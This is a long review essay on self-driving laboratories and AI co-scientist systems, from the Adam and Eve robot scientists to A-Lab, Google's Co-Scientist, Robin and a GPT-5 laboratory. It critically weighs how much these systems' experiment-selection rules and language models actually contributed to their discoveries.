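Much of the hundredfold saving over random choice probably came from not buying one expensive chemical, phosphoenolpyruvate, which a sensible technician would also have avoided. One in five of the possible tests includes it, and if a pair of nutrients costs the sum of their prices, it accounts for nearly 90% of the average price of a randomly chosen test. The threefold saving over cheapest-first choice is better evidence of the value of choosing informative tests, because cheapest-first already avoids expensive chemicals.

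*Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics* (Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, 2001) reported an earlier test of the same approach and found a smaller advantage. As in the 2004 test, the rule saved time, reaching 80% accuracy in four days, against six for random choice and ten for cheapest-first. But cheapest-first spent less money in total, the reverse of the 2004 result.

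Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists also tried the task. The best of them needed about as many rounds as the robot to reach a given accuracy, and the team found no significant difference. With nine people, only a large difference would have been detectable, so the result is fair evidence that the robot's rule was competent but weak evidence that it equalled good scientists. The robot's designers had also already reduced the task to choosing from a list of possible experiments, which a biologist would normally have to come up with.

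For five of the eight genes, tests with the nine nutrients could at best narrow the possibilities to between two and four enzymes. Choosing the experiments better would not have helped, because the team would have needed another nutrient or another kind of test to identify a single enzyme.

### What Adam found

Adam was a much larger machine that could start up to a thousand growth experiments a day without anyone carrying plates. Its logical model covered most of what biologists knew about yeast metabolism. People chose its target, 13 enzymes that yeast evidently had but for which no gene was on record. The program generated 20 hypotheses by searching for yeast genes similar to those in other organisms.

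Sverchkov and Craven say Adam chose experiments by the expected-cost rule. Sparkes and colleagues, who worked on the machine, describe the tests of these 20 hypotheses differently. Adam grew the strain that lacked the candidate gene and a normal strain, each with and without an added nutrient, and repeated every combination many times. Deleting a gene often slows growth for unrelated reasons, so Adam needed to compare the nutrient's effect on the two strains. If the gene makes the enzyme, the nutrient should help the strain lacking it more than the normal one.

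Adam ran such tests for all 20 hypotheses. It could run a thousand experiments a day, so it had little reason to be selective, and this part of the work was closer to following a well-designed fixed list than to searching.

The results supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. Biologists had already published strong evidence for six others, but it was missing from the database Adam used, so Adam's agreement with it was a useful independent check. The team also verified three of Adam's conclusions by hand.

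At least one of Adam's conclusions was probably wrong. Its growth tests, with 11 different nutrients, supported the hypothesis that the gene YIL033C codes for the enzyme glutaminase. But the gene is also known to code for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, and losing that regulation could explain the growth results too. Adam's model could not represent this kind of regulation, so its hypotheses did not include that explanation, and more growth tests would only have added support for the glutaminase hypothesis. Sparkes and colleagues add that the gene may do both jobs.

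### Eve's search for drugs

Adam's successor, Eve, looked for compounds that might treat malaria and other parasitic diseases. According to King, Eve was built to search a large collection of chemicals efficiently, rather than around competing explanations as Adam was. The closest Eve comes to a hypothesis is a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its structure.

Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, searched for drugs using three strains of yeast they had engineered to depend on an enzyme called DHFR. One strain had the malaria parasite's version, another had a drug-resistant parasite's, and the third had the human version. A promising compound stops the first two strains growing but not the third, since a compound that stops all three is probably just poisonous.

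Eve first tested a random part of the collection and retested the compounds that looked active. It then fitted a formula that predicts a molecule's activity by adding up contributions from small chains of atoms within it. The fitting method also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Eve next chose compounds with a high combined score for predicted activity and uncertainty, so that it would test strong candidates and also learn about unfamiliar kinds of molecule.

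Eve chose 64 compounds at a time, since running one at a time would waste most of a plate. A collection of 14,400 compounds contains about 10¹⁷⁷ possible groups of 64, too many to compare, so Eve filled each batch greedily, adding one compound after another.

Eve's best-known result came from testing every compound rather than from this selective search. The team wanted to find new uses for existing drugs, so Eve screened about 1,600 approved drugs and retested the hits. One of them was TNP-470, which drug companies had investigated as a cancer treatment. It blocked the DHFR of *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the malaria parasites, at about a thousandth of the dose needed to block the human enzyme. Eve could test more than 10,000 compounds a day, so an algorithm that skipped some of the 1,600 would have saved very little.

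Williams and colleagues claim that selective testing is cheaper than testing everything, based on an economic model of drug screening. The conclusion is reasonable for collections of a million compounds, where each test uses up a little of a costly sample, but it depends on the model's assumptions about the cost of running a test and of missing a drug.

### Bayesian optimisation step by step

Eve's selective search is a simple case of Bayesian optimisation, which many self-driving laboratories now use. The method suits problems where each experiment returns a number, such as a yield, and the aim is to maximise it. A campaign repeats the following steps.

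1. The program fits a surrogate model to the results so far. The surrogate is a cheap stand-in for the experiment. For any untested settings, it gives a predicted result and a margin of uncertainty.
2. The program scores the untested settings with an acquisition function, a formula that combines the prediction with the uncertainty.
3. The laboratory runs the settings with the best scores, usually as a batch. The new results go into the surrogate, and the program returns to step 1.

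Suppose chemists are trying to produce hydrogen and expect an average mixture of ingredients to give about 10 units, with a standard deviation of 5. The one mixture they have tested gave 20. A common kind of surrogate, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar mixtures give similar results and expresses similarity as a correlation r. In this simple case, the prediction for an untested mixture is 10 + 10r, and its standard deviation is 5 × √(1 − r²).

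The acquisition function here is expected improvement over the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero.

| Untested mixture | Correlation with the tested one | Predicted output | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical | 0.99 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Fairly similar | 0.80 | 18.0 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| Quite different | 0.30 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 0.15 |

The almost identical mixture has the highest predicted output, but it is very unlikely to beat 20 units by much. The quite different one could beat it by a lot, but probably won't. The program picks the fairly similar mixture. If that gives 24 units, the search moves further in the same direction. If it gives 12, the surrogate lowers its predictions for similar mixtures.

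If the robot can run a batch of ten mixtures at once, the ten with the best scores may be nearly identical, and the chemists would learn almost nothing from the last nine. One common remedy is to choose the mixtures one at a time, refitting the surrogate after each choice as if the result had come out exactly as predicted. This lowers the uncertainty around the mixture just chosen, so the next one tends to be less similar to it.

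Choosing experiments in batches is still one-step selection. The program takes account of the other experiments in the batch when it chooses each one, but it does not plan how it will use the results.

### The mobile robotic chemist

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that moved freely around a laboratory and operated its instruments. Its task was to improve a photocatalyst, a material that uses light to release hydrogen from water, by adjusting ten variables in the recipe. Over eight days the robot ran 688 experiments, which it chose in batches by Bayesian optimisation. The best mixtures were six times as active as the starting ones.

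Nobody could have tried every recipe. Even with only three levels for each of the ten variables, there are 59,049 combinations, which would have taken the robot nearly two years at 86 a day. *The robotic chemist*, a blog post on chem.vander-lingen.nl, gives the full number of possible experiments as nearly 100 million.

That comparison overstates the algorithm's advantage, though, because no competent chemist would test a full grid either. The sixfold figure is the best mixture's performance relative to the original. To learn what the selection rule contributed, we would need to know how good the best of 688 randomly chosen mixtures would have been. With ten variables, some of them harmful, that mixture could have been quite good or very poor. The search also usefully dropped harmful ingredients and kept helpful ones, which the best recipe alone does not show.

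People made many of the choices before the robot started, testing 30 candidate materials and deciding which ten variables it could change. The search did not test an explanation, although chemists could look for one afterwards in the 688 results.

Burger told LabOnline in *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst* that the biggest challenge was making the system robust, since a robot that makes thousands of delicate movements can fail at only a few of them. Choosing experiments was apparently easier. The robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours. The team needed about two years to set it up and, according to ChemistryViews, estimated that a person working by hand might need months for a similar study.

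By those figures, the first study did not justify the effort. The team expected to transfer the methods to other problems much faster, which could make the two years worthwhile. The decision to spend that time was the same sort as the yeast laboratory's decision to spend four weeks on a chemical test. People made it, and the robot's algorithm only compared mixtures.

### A-Lab's new materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes solid compounds by heating mixed powders. In 2023, it tried to make a series of materials that calculations had predicted to be stable, or very nearly so. The predictions came from the Materials Project, a public database, and were cross-checked against similar data from Google DeepMind.

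For each target, a program trained on published papers proposed up to five recipes by finding similar known materials and copying how chemists had made them. Another program proposed a temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystal from how it scatters X-rays. If more than half of the product was the target, the attempt counted as a success. Otherwise, an active-learning program chose further recipes.

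*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) explains how that program chose experiments. It assumes that powders react two at a time. If the early reactions release nearly all the energy, the last one, which forms the target, hardly proceeds. So the program looks for ingredients that leave a large energy drop for the last reaction.

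For one target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first ingredients formed two intermediate compounds with only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom left to release. The program switched to ingredients that formed a different intermediate, with 77 thousandths left, and the yield rose by about 70%. It also recorded every pair of substances that reacted, 88 in all. If a new recipe would lead to intermediates already observed, the laboratory did not need to try it at higher temperatures, which could remove up to 80% of the recipes still to be tested.

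The program ranked recipes by how likely each was to produce the target, and it stopped when one worked. The steps it worked through were chemical reactions inside a single experiment, so this was not look-ahead planning over a series of experiments.

### What the correction changed

The original paper claimed that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Other researchers then doubted that the diffraction patterns identified the compounds unambiguously and questioned whether the materials were new.

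*Nature* has since published a correction, *Author Correction* (2026), in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also removed one compound that had mistakenly been in the training data, leaving 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 successes, or 63% of the targets. The other four were inconclusive because X-ray diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from other known substances. Independent reviewers checked the reanalysis.

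The defence about the word "new" is not very satisfying, since a reader of *Nature* would naturally take a novel compound to be one that nobody had made before. Reviewers of the field took it that way, and both *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* and *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* give the original count and call the compounds novel or new. A laboratory that learns its recipes from published papers, as A-Lab did, can pick up errors of this sort from later papers.

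Making a material that was new to the platform still shows that the laboratory could make it without having seen a recipe, which it would need to do for a material that nobody has made. But a discovery, as defined earlier, is a finding new to science, and the corrected paper does not establish that A-Lab discovered any of the 36 materials.

The episode also shows how much the discovery loop depends on interpreting results correctly. The mobile chemist's instruments directly measured hydrogen, the quantity the robot was trying to increase. A-Lab had to infer what a powder was from a pattern, and some patterns fit more than one answer. When the software read an ambiguous pattern as success, the laboratory stopped working on that target. If the four inconclusive targets had not actually been made, the loop ended too soon on all four, and a better rule for choosing recipes would not have helped.

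Calculations usually assume that each kind of atom sits in its own fixed place in the crystal, but in a real sample two metals may share places more or less at random. Szymanski and colleagues counted either the ordered or the disordered version as a success. This is a defensible way to test whether a recipe works, but it makes novelty harder to judge, because a compound predicted to be ordered may already be known in a disordered form.

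Further diffraction measurements could not have established novelty, because novelty depends on what other chemists have already made. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) argues that a self-driving laboratory's results support the claim that it made or improved its targets under stated criteria, but do not automatically support a claim of novelty. Li suggests that every result should be reported with the stronger claim that it does not support. This would have caught the problem here if somebody had noticed the difference between the two claims.

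### How much does the choosing save?

Measuring the effect of a selection rule directly would require running the same campaign twice, once with the rule and once without it. Sverchkov and Craven point out that this is usually impractical, because nobody wants to pay for a second set of experiments just to test the software. The Aberystwyth group could do it in 2004 because growth tests were fairly cheap and the answers were already known.

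Researchers more often use simulations or old data. With old data, they hide the results of completed experiments and reveal each one only when the algorithm selects that experiment. Atias and colleagues used this method to compare two rules for choosing experiments to work out how signals pass between proteins in human cells. One rule chose the experiment with the highest expected information gain. The other looked for two networks that both fitted the existing data as well as possible, and chose the experiment for which their predictions differed most. The second rule did better, although both look one step ahead, so one-step rules can differ a good deal in performance. The archives were small, though, with 34 experiments for one system and 14 for the other.

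Yeang and colleagues used expected information gain to rank possible gene deletions in yeast, for a network in which many interactions had more than one explanation. Biologists carried out the four top-ranked deletions for one part of the network, and the results settled 60 interactions. That is a lot for four experiments, but the study did not compare them with four that a biologist would have picked.

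Active learning accounted for roughly a sixth of A-Lab's successes. Of the 36 materials the lab confirmed, 30 came from recipes copied from the literature. Active learning improved the yield for nine targets, including six hard cases in which these recipes had produced nothing.

Eleven of the 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow. Szymanski and colleagues reground some of the failed products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more of the targets. Any solid-state chemist knows to try this, but the laboratory's program could not, because regrinding and reheating a product was not on its list of permitted actions. For those two targets, adding actions to the list would have helped more than improving how the program chose from it.

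None of these campaigns compared a look-ahead planner with a one-step rule. Planning ahead would probably have helped little in most of them, because the experiments were all of one kind and each was informative whatever the order. A-Lab is the most promising exception. Its record of reactions was shared between targets, so a recipe for one material could reveal a reaction that mattered for several others. For example, Szymanski and colleagues think the laboratory could learn from enough reaction data that phosphate ingredients evaporate when heated unless another ingredient captures them first. A-Lab gained such knowledge only as a by-product of trying to make its current target, whereas a planner might run an unpromising recipe early because the result could help with the remaining targets.

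The table sorts the systems into the four grades of planning, from following a fixed list to pursuing open-ended goals. Two systems appear twice because they chose experiments differently at different stages.

| System | Goal that people set | What it could choose from | How it chose | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 robot | Match eight yeast genes to their enzymes | 360 growth tests | Lowest estimated total cost | One-step selection, with a rough estimate of later costs |
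| Adam | Find the genes for 13 yeast enzymes | Growth tests on strains lacking a candidate gene | Tested all 20 hypotheses | Mostly a fixed list |
| Eve, testing known drugs | Block parasite enzymes and spare the human one | About 1,600 approved drugs | Tested every drug | Fixed list |
| Eve, selective search | The same | Untested compounds in its collection | Predicted activity and uncertainty, 64 at a time | One-step selection |
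| Mobile robotic chemist | Produce more hydrogen | Mixtures with ten variables | Bayesian optimisation in batches | One-step selection |
| A-Lab, first recipes | Make 57 listed compounds | Up to five recipes per target | Similarity to published recipes | Fixed list |
| A-Lab, later recipes | The same | Other ingredients and temperatures | Most energy left for the final reaction | One-step selection |

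## Who does the planning in AI co-scientist systems?

A-Lab ranks its recipes by a rule that anyone can read in its code. Many newer systems instead ask a language model what to try next, and nobody can tell from the model's parameters how far ahead it looks. But researchers usually describe their systems in enough detail to show whether a language model, deterministic software, or a person carried out each stage of the discovery loop.

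An AI co-scientist uses language models to propose and rank hypotheses or experiments, usually for people to test. An early example is Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built in 2023. According to King, it combined language models with internet search, technical documentation, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry tasks. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* counts it among the studies that helped define autonomous discovery as a field.

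Later systems mostly divide the work among agents. An agent here is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, with instructions for one role and access to tools such as a search engine.

### Google's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist, which is unrelated to Boiko's system, runs a team of agents built on the company's Gemini models. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. They posted a preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published the work in May 2026.

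A scientist types in a research goal, which can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The system turns the goal into a list of preferences, constraints and criteria for judging proposals. Six agents then work on the goal, often at the same time.

1. The Generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
2. The Reflection agent reviews each draft for correctness, quality and novelty, as a journal's referee would.
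3. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and keeps a league table.
4. The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses so that the system can drop duplicates.
5. The Evolution agent rewrites the leading hypotheses, for example by combining or simplifying them.
6. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates and passes them to the other agents as advice.

Another agent, the Supervisor, shares out the computing time and decides when to stop.

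The league table uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A language model picks the winner of each comparison between two hypotheses after a simulated debate. Under the Elo formula, a hypothesis rated 1,400 has a 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)), or 76%, chance of beating one rated 1,200. On a common setting, the favourite gains about 8 points for a win and the underdog about 24.

Co-Scientist makes many comparisons, but among ideas rather than experiments. It receives no new measurements between the first draft and the final ranking, much like BACON, which searched through formulas without affecting the data it received. The Supervisor agent does plan, but only the use of computing time, by deciding what the other agents should do next.

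Averaged over 203 research goals, ratings rose steadily as the system spent more time on a problem. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are the system's own judgement, which they did not check against an independent standard. They also asked biomedical experts to rank four AI systems' answers to 11 goals the experts had written. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Its lead was small, since the four ranks average 2.5, and Gottweis and colleagues say they need larger studies to draw reliable conclusions.

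Bisht and colleagues object to this whole design. They argue that agents that criticise and rank only reorder ideas the underlying model has already produced, and do not make unusual ideas any likelier. The objection applies less to the Evolution agent, which writes new hypotheses, but that agent uses the same underlying model, and even models from different companies tend to propose similar ideas.

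### What happened to Co-Scientist's ideas in the laboratory

Experts took part in all three projects that tested the system's proposals. In the largest, Google's team gave the system a list of 2,300 approved drugs and asked which might treat cancers that doctors do not yet use them for. The laboratory tests concentrated on acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists received the 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five. The researchers used the system's reasoning and a clinical expert's advice to choose which cells to test them on.

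Three of the five drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. The most potent was binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma. An earlier trial had already tested it in leukaemia patients whose disease had returned and found little benefit. Co-Scientist suggested using it as part of a patient's first treatment instead, which experiments on cells in a dish cannot test.

The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three from the system's list, and one, KIRA6, worked on some cells. The table shows the concentration that cut growth by half, so a lower figure means a stronger effect.

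| Cells | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, not leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues point to the 18-fold gap between KG-1a leukaemia cells and TK6 control cells as a possible safety margin. But KIRA6 affected HL-60 and MOLM-13 only at five to ten times the concentration that affected the control cells, so a dose strong enough to stop those leukaemias would harm other cells first. The evidence supports KIRA6 for one kind of leukaemia cell, and they interpret it the same way.

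The system also proposed seven combinations of drugs. Five worked better in one type of leukaemia cell than expected from the drugs' separate effects, three did so in another, and two did so in both. All these success rates are hard to interpret without a comparison set of drugs that oncologists picked unaided. The rates also depend partly on the oncologists' judgement, because they chose which of the system's candidates to test.

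In the second project, Co-Scientist looked for ways to treat liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. Experts selected its three top-ranked targets, all mechanisms that control which genes are active. Drugs against two of the three reduced scarring in organoids without poisoning the cells. Organoids are small clumps of tissue grown in the laboratory, in this case from human liver cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States for a cancer.

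The third project is the most striking test of hypothesis-making. Some pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, turn up in many species of bacteria, and biologists wanted to know how they spread so widely. A research group had worked out the answer in its laboratory but had not yet published it. The pieces of DNA make their own protective shells and attach them to the tails of different viruses, which lets them enter different hosts. The group gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background, and two days later the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's answer.

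Because the answer was unpublished, the system could not have looked it up. However, the researchers had already found that the question was worth asking and had an answer, while a system choosing its own problems would have had to find this question among many others. They had also designed and run the experiments that established the answer before they consulted the system. The project is therefore good evidence that a language model can supply a missing hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether one can choose experiments.

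Gottweis and colleagues describe connecting Co-Scientist to laboratory robots in a closed loop as a future goal. They add that the system relies on open-access papers and has few results from failed experiments to draw on, because scientists seldom publish them.

### What Robin's second round took from its first

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses experimental results to propose the next experiments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, which has few treatments and is a common cause of blindness in old age.

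A person typed the name of the disease. Robin wrote general questions about it, and an agent called Crow answered them from the literature. Robin then proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test, and a language model judge compared the proposals in pairs. The winning proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the light-sensitive cells of the eye. This layer swallows worn-out material from the light-sensitive cells, and does so less well in people with the disease. Robin next listed 30 existing drugs that might help it swallow more. A second literature agent, Falcon, wrote a report on each drug, and the judge ranked the drugs.

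Ghareeb and colleagues tested the top five, although FutureHouse's own account, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), reports ten. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensitive cells, but the team used beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, because those were available.

The best drug in this round was Y-27632, which blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. The team looked into why Robin had chosen it and found that the literature search had turned up a paper reporting that Y-27632 improves swallowing in the same kind of cell from human donors. The first round therefore mostly confirmed a result that a specialist could have read in the literature.

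Based on this result, Robin proposed measuring which genes became more active in the treated cells. The team did so and found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. Robin also proposed a new list of drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

The second round built on the first round's finding that blocking ROCK works. It was sensible to try ripasudil, which is related to the winning drug and which doctors already put in patients' eyes. This is one-step selection, as a competent pharmacologist might practise it. The gene measurement was a different kind of experiment, meant to explain the first result. It pointed to a possible new drug target, but ripasudil came from the drug tests.

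Ripasudil increased swallowing in both analyses of the experiment, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Finch, the agent that analysed the data, calculated a 7.5-fold increase, whereas a human analysis gave 1.75-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues explain that the human analyst subtracted the background glow of cells without beads, but they also report that this background was minimal, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. It is also unclear whether ripasudil is better than Y-27632, because the team used five times as high a concentration of ripasudil. They agree that a proper comparison would need more doses.

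In the version of Robin used for these experiments, a language model chose which agent to call at each stage. It almost always called them in the same order, so the team replaced that part with a fixed program, which was more stable and easier to use. Language models still fill in the content of each stage, but people now set the order of the stages in advance.

Experts also compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and another language model turned their choices into instructions for the judge. With these instructions, the judge's top ten included on average about seven of the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as expected by chance. Finch depended heavily on instructions that specialists had refined, and the loop was to continue until a person was satisfied with a drug. Rodriques and colleagues therefore overstate the AI's role when they write that "the intellectual framework was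 entirely AI-driven".

Robin's makers have been more modest elsewhere, saying that the result was not yet a "move-37" moment, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. The phrase refers to a 2016 move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that astonished expert players. By the time *Nature* published the Robin paper in May 2026, the team had added tests on human retinal cells grown from stem cells. Robin had also proposed KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Nature Asia reports that both the Robin and Co-Scientist teams intend to always keep a scientist in the loop.

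### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

In Robin's project, people did the physical work, which limited it to a few dozen drug tests. A robotic laboratory can run thousands of experiments and return the results to a model without anyone moving plates by hand. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a language model released by OpenAI in August 2025, to Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the project in detail in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

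The team told GPT-5 to minimise the cost per gram of a protein made by cell-free protein synthesis. In this method, biologists break cells open and use the resulting extract, called lysate, to make proteins in a tube. The mixture also needs DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and many other ingredients. The team chose a fluorescent protein because a machine can measure the amount of it from its brightness.

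In each round, GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures on each, and a checking program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots made the mixtures, left them for about 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates. There were six rounds, which Smith and colleagues number from 0. People made changes along the way.

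| Round | Plates | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | Reformulated some ingredients to make the robots' measurements more consistent |
| 1 | 32 | Asked GPT-5 to rank its requests for new ingredients, then bought those on sale |
| 2 | 64 | Afterwards, improved the lysate and the DNA |
| 3 | 48 | Gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and a rival team's recipe |
| 4 | 62 | No major change |
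| 5 | 128 | Chose among GPT-5's designs in a new way |

The best mixture produced protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the recipe by Olsen and colleagues. It also made 3.04 grams per litre, while theirs made 2.39.

GPT-5's choices account for only part of this 40% saving. Based on the published figures, the rival mixture costs about $1,676 per litre and the new one about $1,283, so roughly half of the saving per gram comes from the lower cost per litre and half from a higher yield. Most of the saving per litre comes from using less lysate and DNA, which make up more than 90% of the rival recipe's cost. The standard protocol fixed the amounts of both in every mixture, at 25% lysate (30% in the rival recipe) and 5 units of DNA (about 8.7 in the rival recipe), so GPT-5 could vary only the other ingredients.

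The higher yield may come partly from the improved lysate and not only from GPT-5's mixtures. Smith and colleagues compared their results with the rival team's published figures, which came from a different laboratory. The big improvement in round 3 is also hard to interpret, because people had changed the lysate, the DNA, the data and the model's tools at once. Round 4 is the best evidence that the loop itself worked, because costs fell and yields rose again even though people had changed little. A fairer test of GPT-5 would have given Bayesian optimisation the same number of plates.

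Smith and colleagues tested one way of selecting experiments. GPT-5 produced about twice as many designs as they needed. In the first three rounds, a second language model, told to act as the head of a laboratory, scored the designs. In rounds 3 and 4, the team chose at random among the designs that passed the checking program. Costs still fell, and some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, so the second model's scoring seems to have added little.

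GPT-5's requests for ingredients are more relevant to planning. It suggested more than 20 that were not on its list, with reasons, and several ended up in the best mixtures. It proposed some cheap building blocks of RNA before anyone had shown it the rival recipe that relies on them. Unlike A-Lab's program, which had no way to ask for regrinding although it would have helped, GPT-5 could make requests, and people decided which to grant. Most of the enzymes it requested were not on sale, so it could not use them.

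GPT-5's notes after the first results also recorded that readings from identical mixtures varied by more than 40%. People then tested ingredients by hand, found that some were coming out of solution or dispensing badly, and fixed them, which brought the typical variation down to 17%. Look-ahead planning recommends this sort of work, since cleaner measurements made every later plate more informative. GPT-5 reported the problem, but people decided to pause to address it and knew what to do. Bisht and colleagues point out that such practical knowledge rarely appears in published papers, so a model trained on them will lack much of it.

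Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5's design would have overfilled the wells. In the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so the robots filled the whole plate with only two sugars. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots. Smith and colleagues chose this division of labour so that GPT-5 could work on the biology instead of debugging machines.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states the main limits of its result: it covers one protein and one type of lysate, and the work needed experienced operators. The team also tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, and the mixture produced six of them in amounts large enough to see by a standard method.

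### Who found Anthropic's enzyme system?

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a discovery for which it gave the model much more credit. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the work of a biology laboratory that the company had set up in the spring, and says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

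Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people wrote the initial instructions and about 950 agents then spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. Their search turned up over 200,000 genes that code for a single kind of enzyme, and they chose 20 of these to examine in more detail. One agent reported something odd in viruses that infect bacteria. A string of short, repeated pieces of DNA lay next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, has a similar layout. People then ran all the laboratory experiments.

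According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic claims that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the larger system around it, which includes repeats and an extra protein. The company calls this system ART. Nobody yet knows what it does, though early experiments suggest that scientists might be able to program it as they program CRISPR.

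The agents' part of this work was closer to Swanson's discovery in the medical literature than to a self-driving laboratory. The agents looked for a pattern in DNA sequences that other people had already collected. Choosing 20 leads from 200,000 genes takes judgement about what is worth pursuing, but it does not require planning several experiments ahead. The agents' main advantage was scale, since 950 of them working for 21 hours did about 20,000 hours of searching.

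Within days, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed the claim that Claude had made the discovery independently. He said the finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If some of what the group told Claude reached the agents, through the model's training or in some other way, an agent may have recalled the pattern instead of finding it in the DNA. Otherwise, two groups found the same thing separately, which often happens in science. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes separate discovery somewhat more plausible. The match between Claude's finding and the Copenhagen work doesn't show which happened, because the two would match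 in either case. To find out, someone, preferably from outside Anthropic, would have to check what text the model was trained on and what the agents looked up.

The dispute also shows a problem with testing such systems on unpublished results, as the gene-transfer researchers did with Co-Scientist. Those researchers knew what they had told the system, but when many scientists discuss unfinished work with the same commercial model, the fact that an answer is unpublished is weaker evidence that the model worked it out.

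If the Copenhagen group is right, people contributed more to this discovery than Anthropic said, because researchers had also supplied the hypothesis. Either way, people ran the experiments, and it will take many more to find out what ART does.

### Which stages people keep

The three systems that reported laboratory work in most detail divide the discovery loop differently.

| Stage | Co-Scientist, leukaemia | Robin | GPT-5 and Ginkgo |
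|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People | People | People |
| Proposing hypotheses | Model | Model | Model |
| Choosing what to test | Model ranked, people chose | Model ranked, people tested from the top | Model, within limits that software enforced |
| Designing the test | People, with some advice from the model | Model outlined it, people adapted it | People wrote the protocol, model chose the mixtures |
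| Running it | People | People | Robots, with people supplying materials |
| Interpreting the result | People | Model, with people checking | Mostly model |
| Choosing what to do next | People | Model proposed, people decided when to stop | Model, with people changing the set-up between rounds |

The GPT-5 and Ginkgo project came closest to a closed loop. Over six months, the model chose thousands of mixtures, using the results of each round to choose the next. The project was at about level 3 on King's scale of autonomy, since people still set the question and the limits. It also had the narrowest goal of the three, which was to reduce a single number. Robin and Co-Scientist had to come up with explanations and treatments, and people did more of the work.

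Robots make the physical stages of research easier to automate, and research on computer programs has almost no physical stages. A machine-learning experiment is a program, so an AI agent can run it without help. *The more you automate, the less you see* sorts seven systems by the stages of research they cover. The only three it lists as proposing hypotheses, running experiments and writing papers all work in computer science. Even in that field, judging whether an answer is good is probably harder to automate than running the experiment.

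None of the laboratory projects needed the model to plan a long series of experiments. Robin's second round and GPT-5's later plates each built on the results so far, as one-step selection does. People made the decisions whose benefits came only later, such as improving the lysate, buying new ingredients or fixing the measurements, though sometimes a model had suggested them. It is hard to say whether the models could have made these decisions themselves, because the teams mostly did not let them. GPT-5 could not order supplies, for example, and Robin could not decide to spend a month on a better test.

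Bisht and colleagues think the models are the main limit. They cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the surrounding program accounted for 1.5%. If so, adding more agents or a cleverer Supervisor would help much less than a better model. This fits Robin, which did not need a language model to decide the order of its agents.

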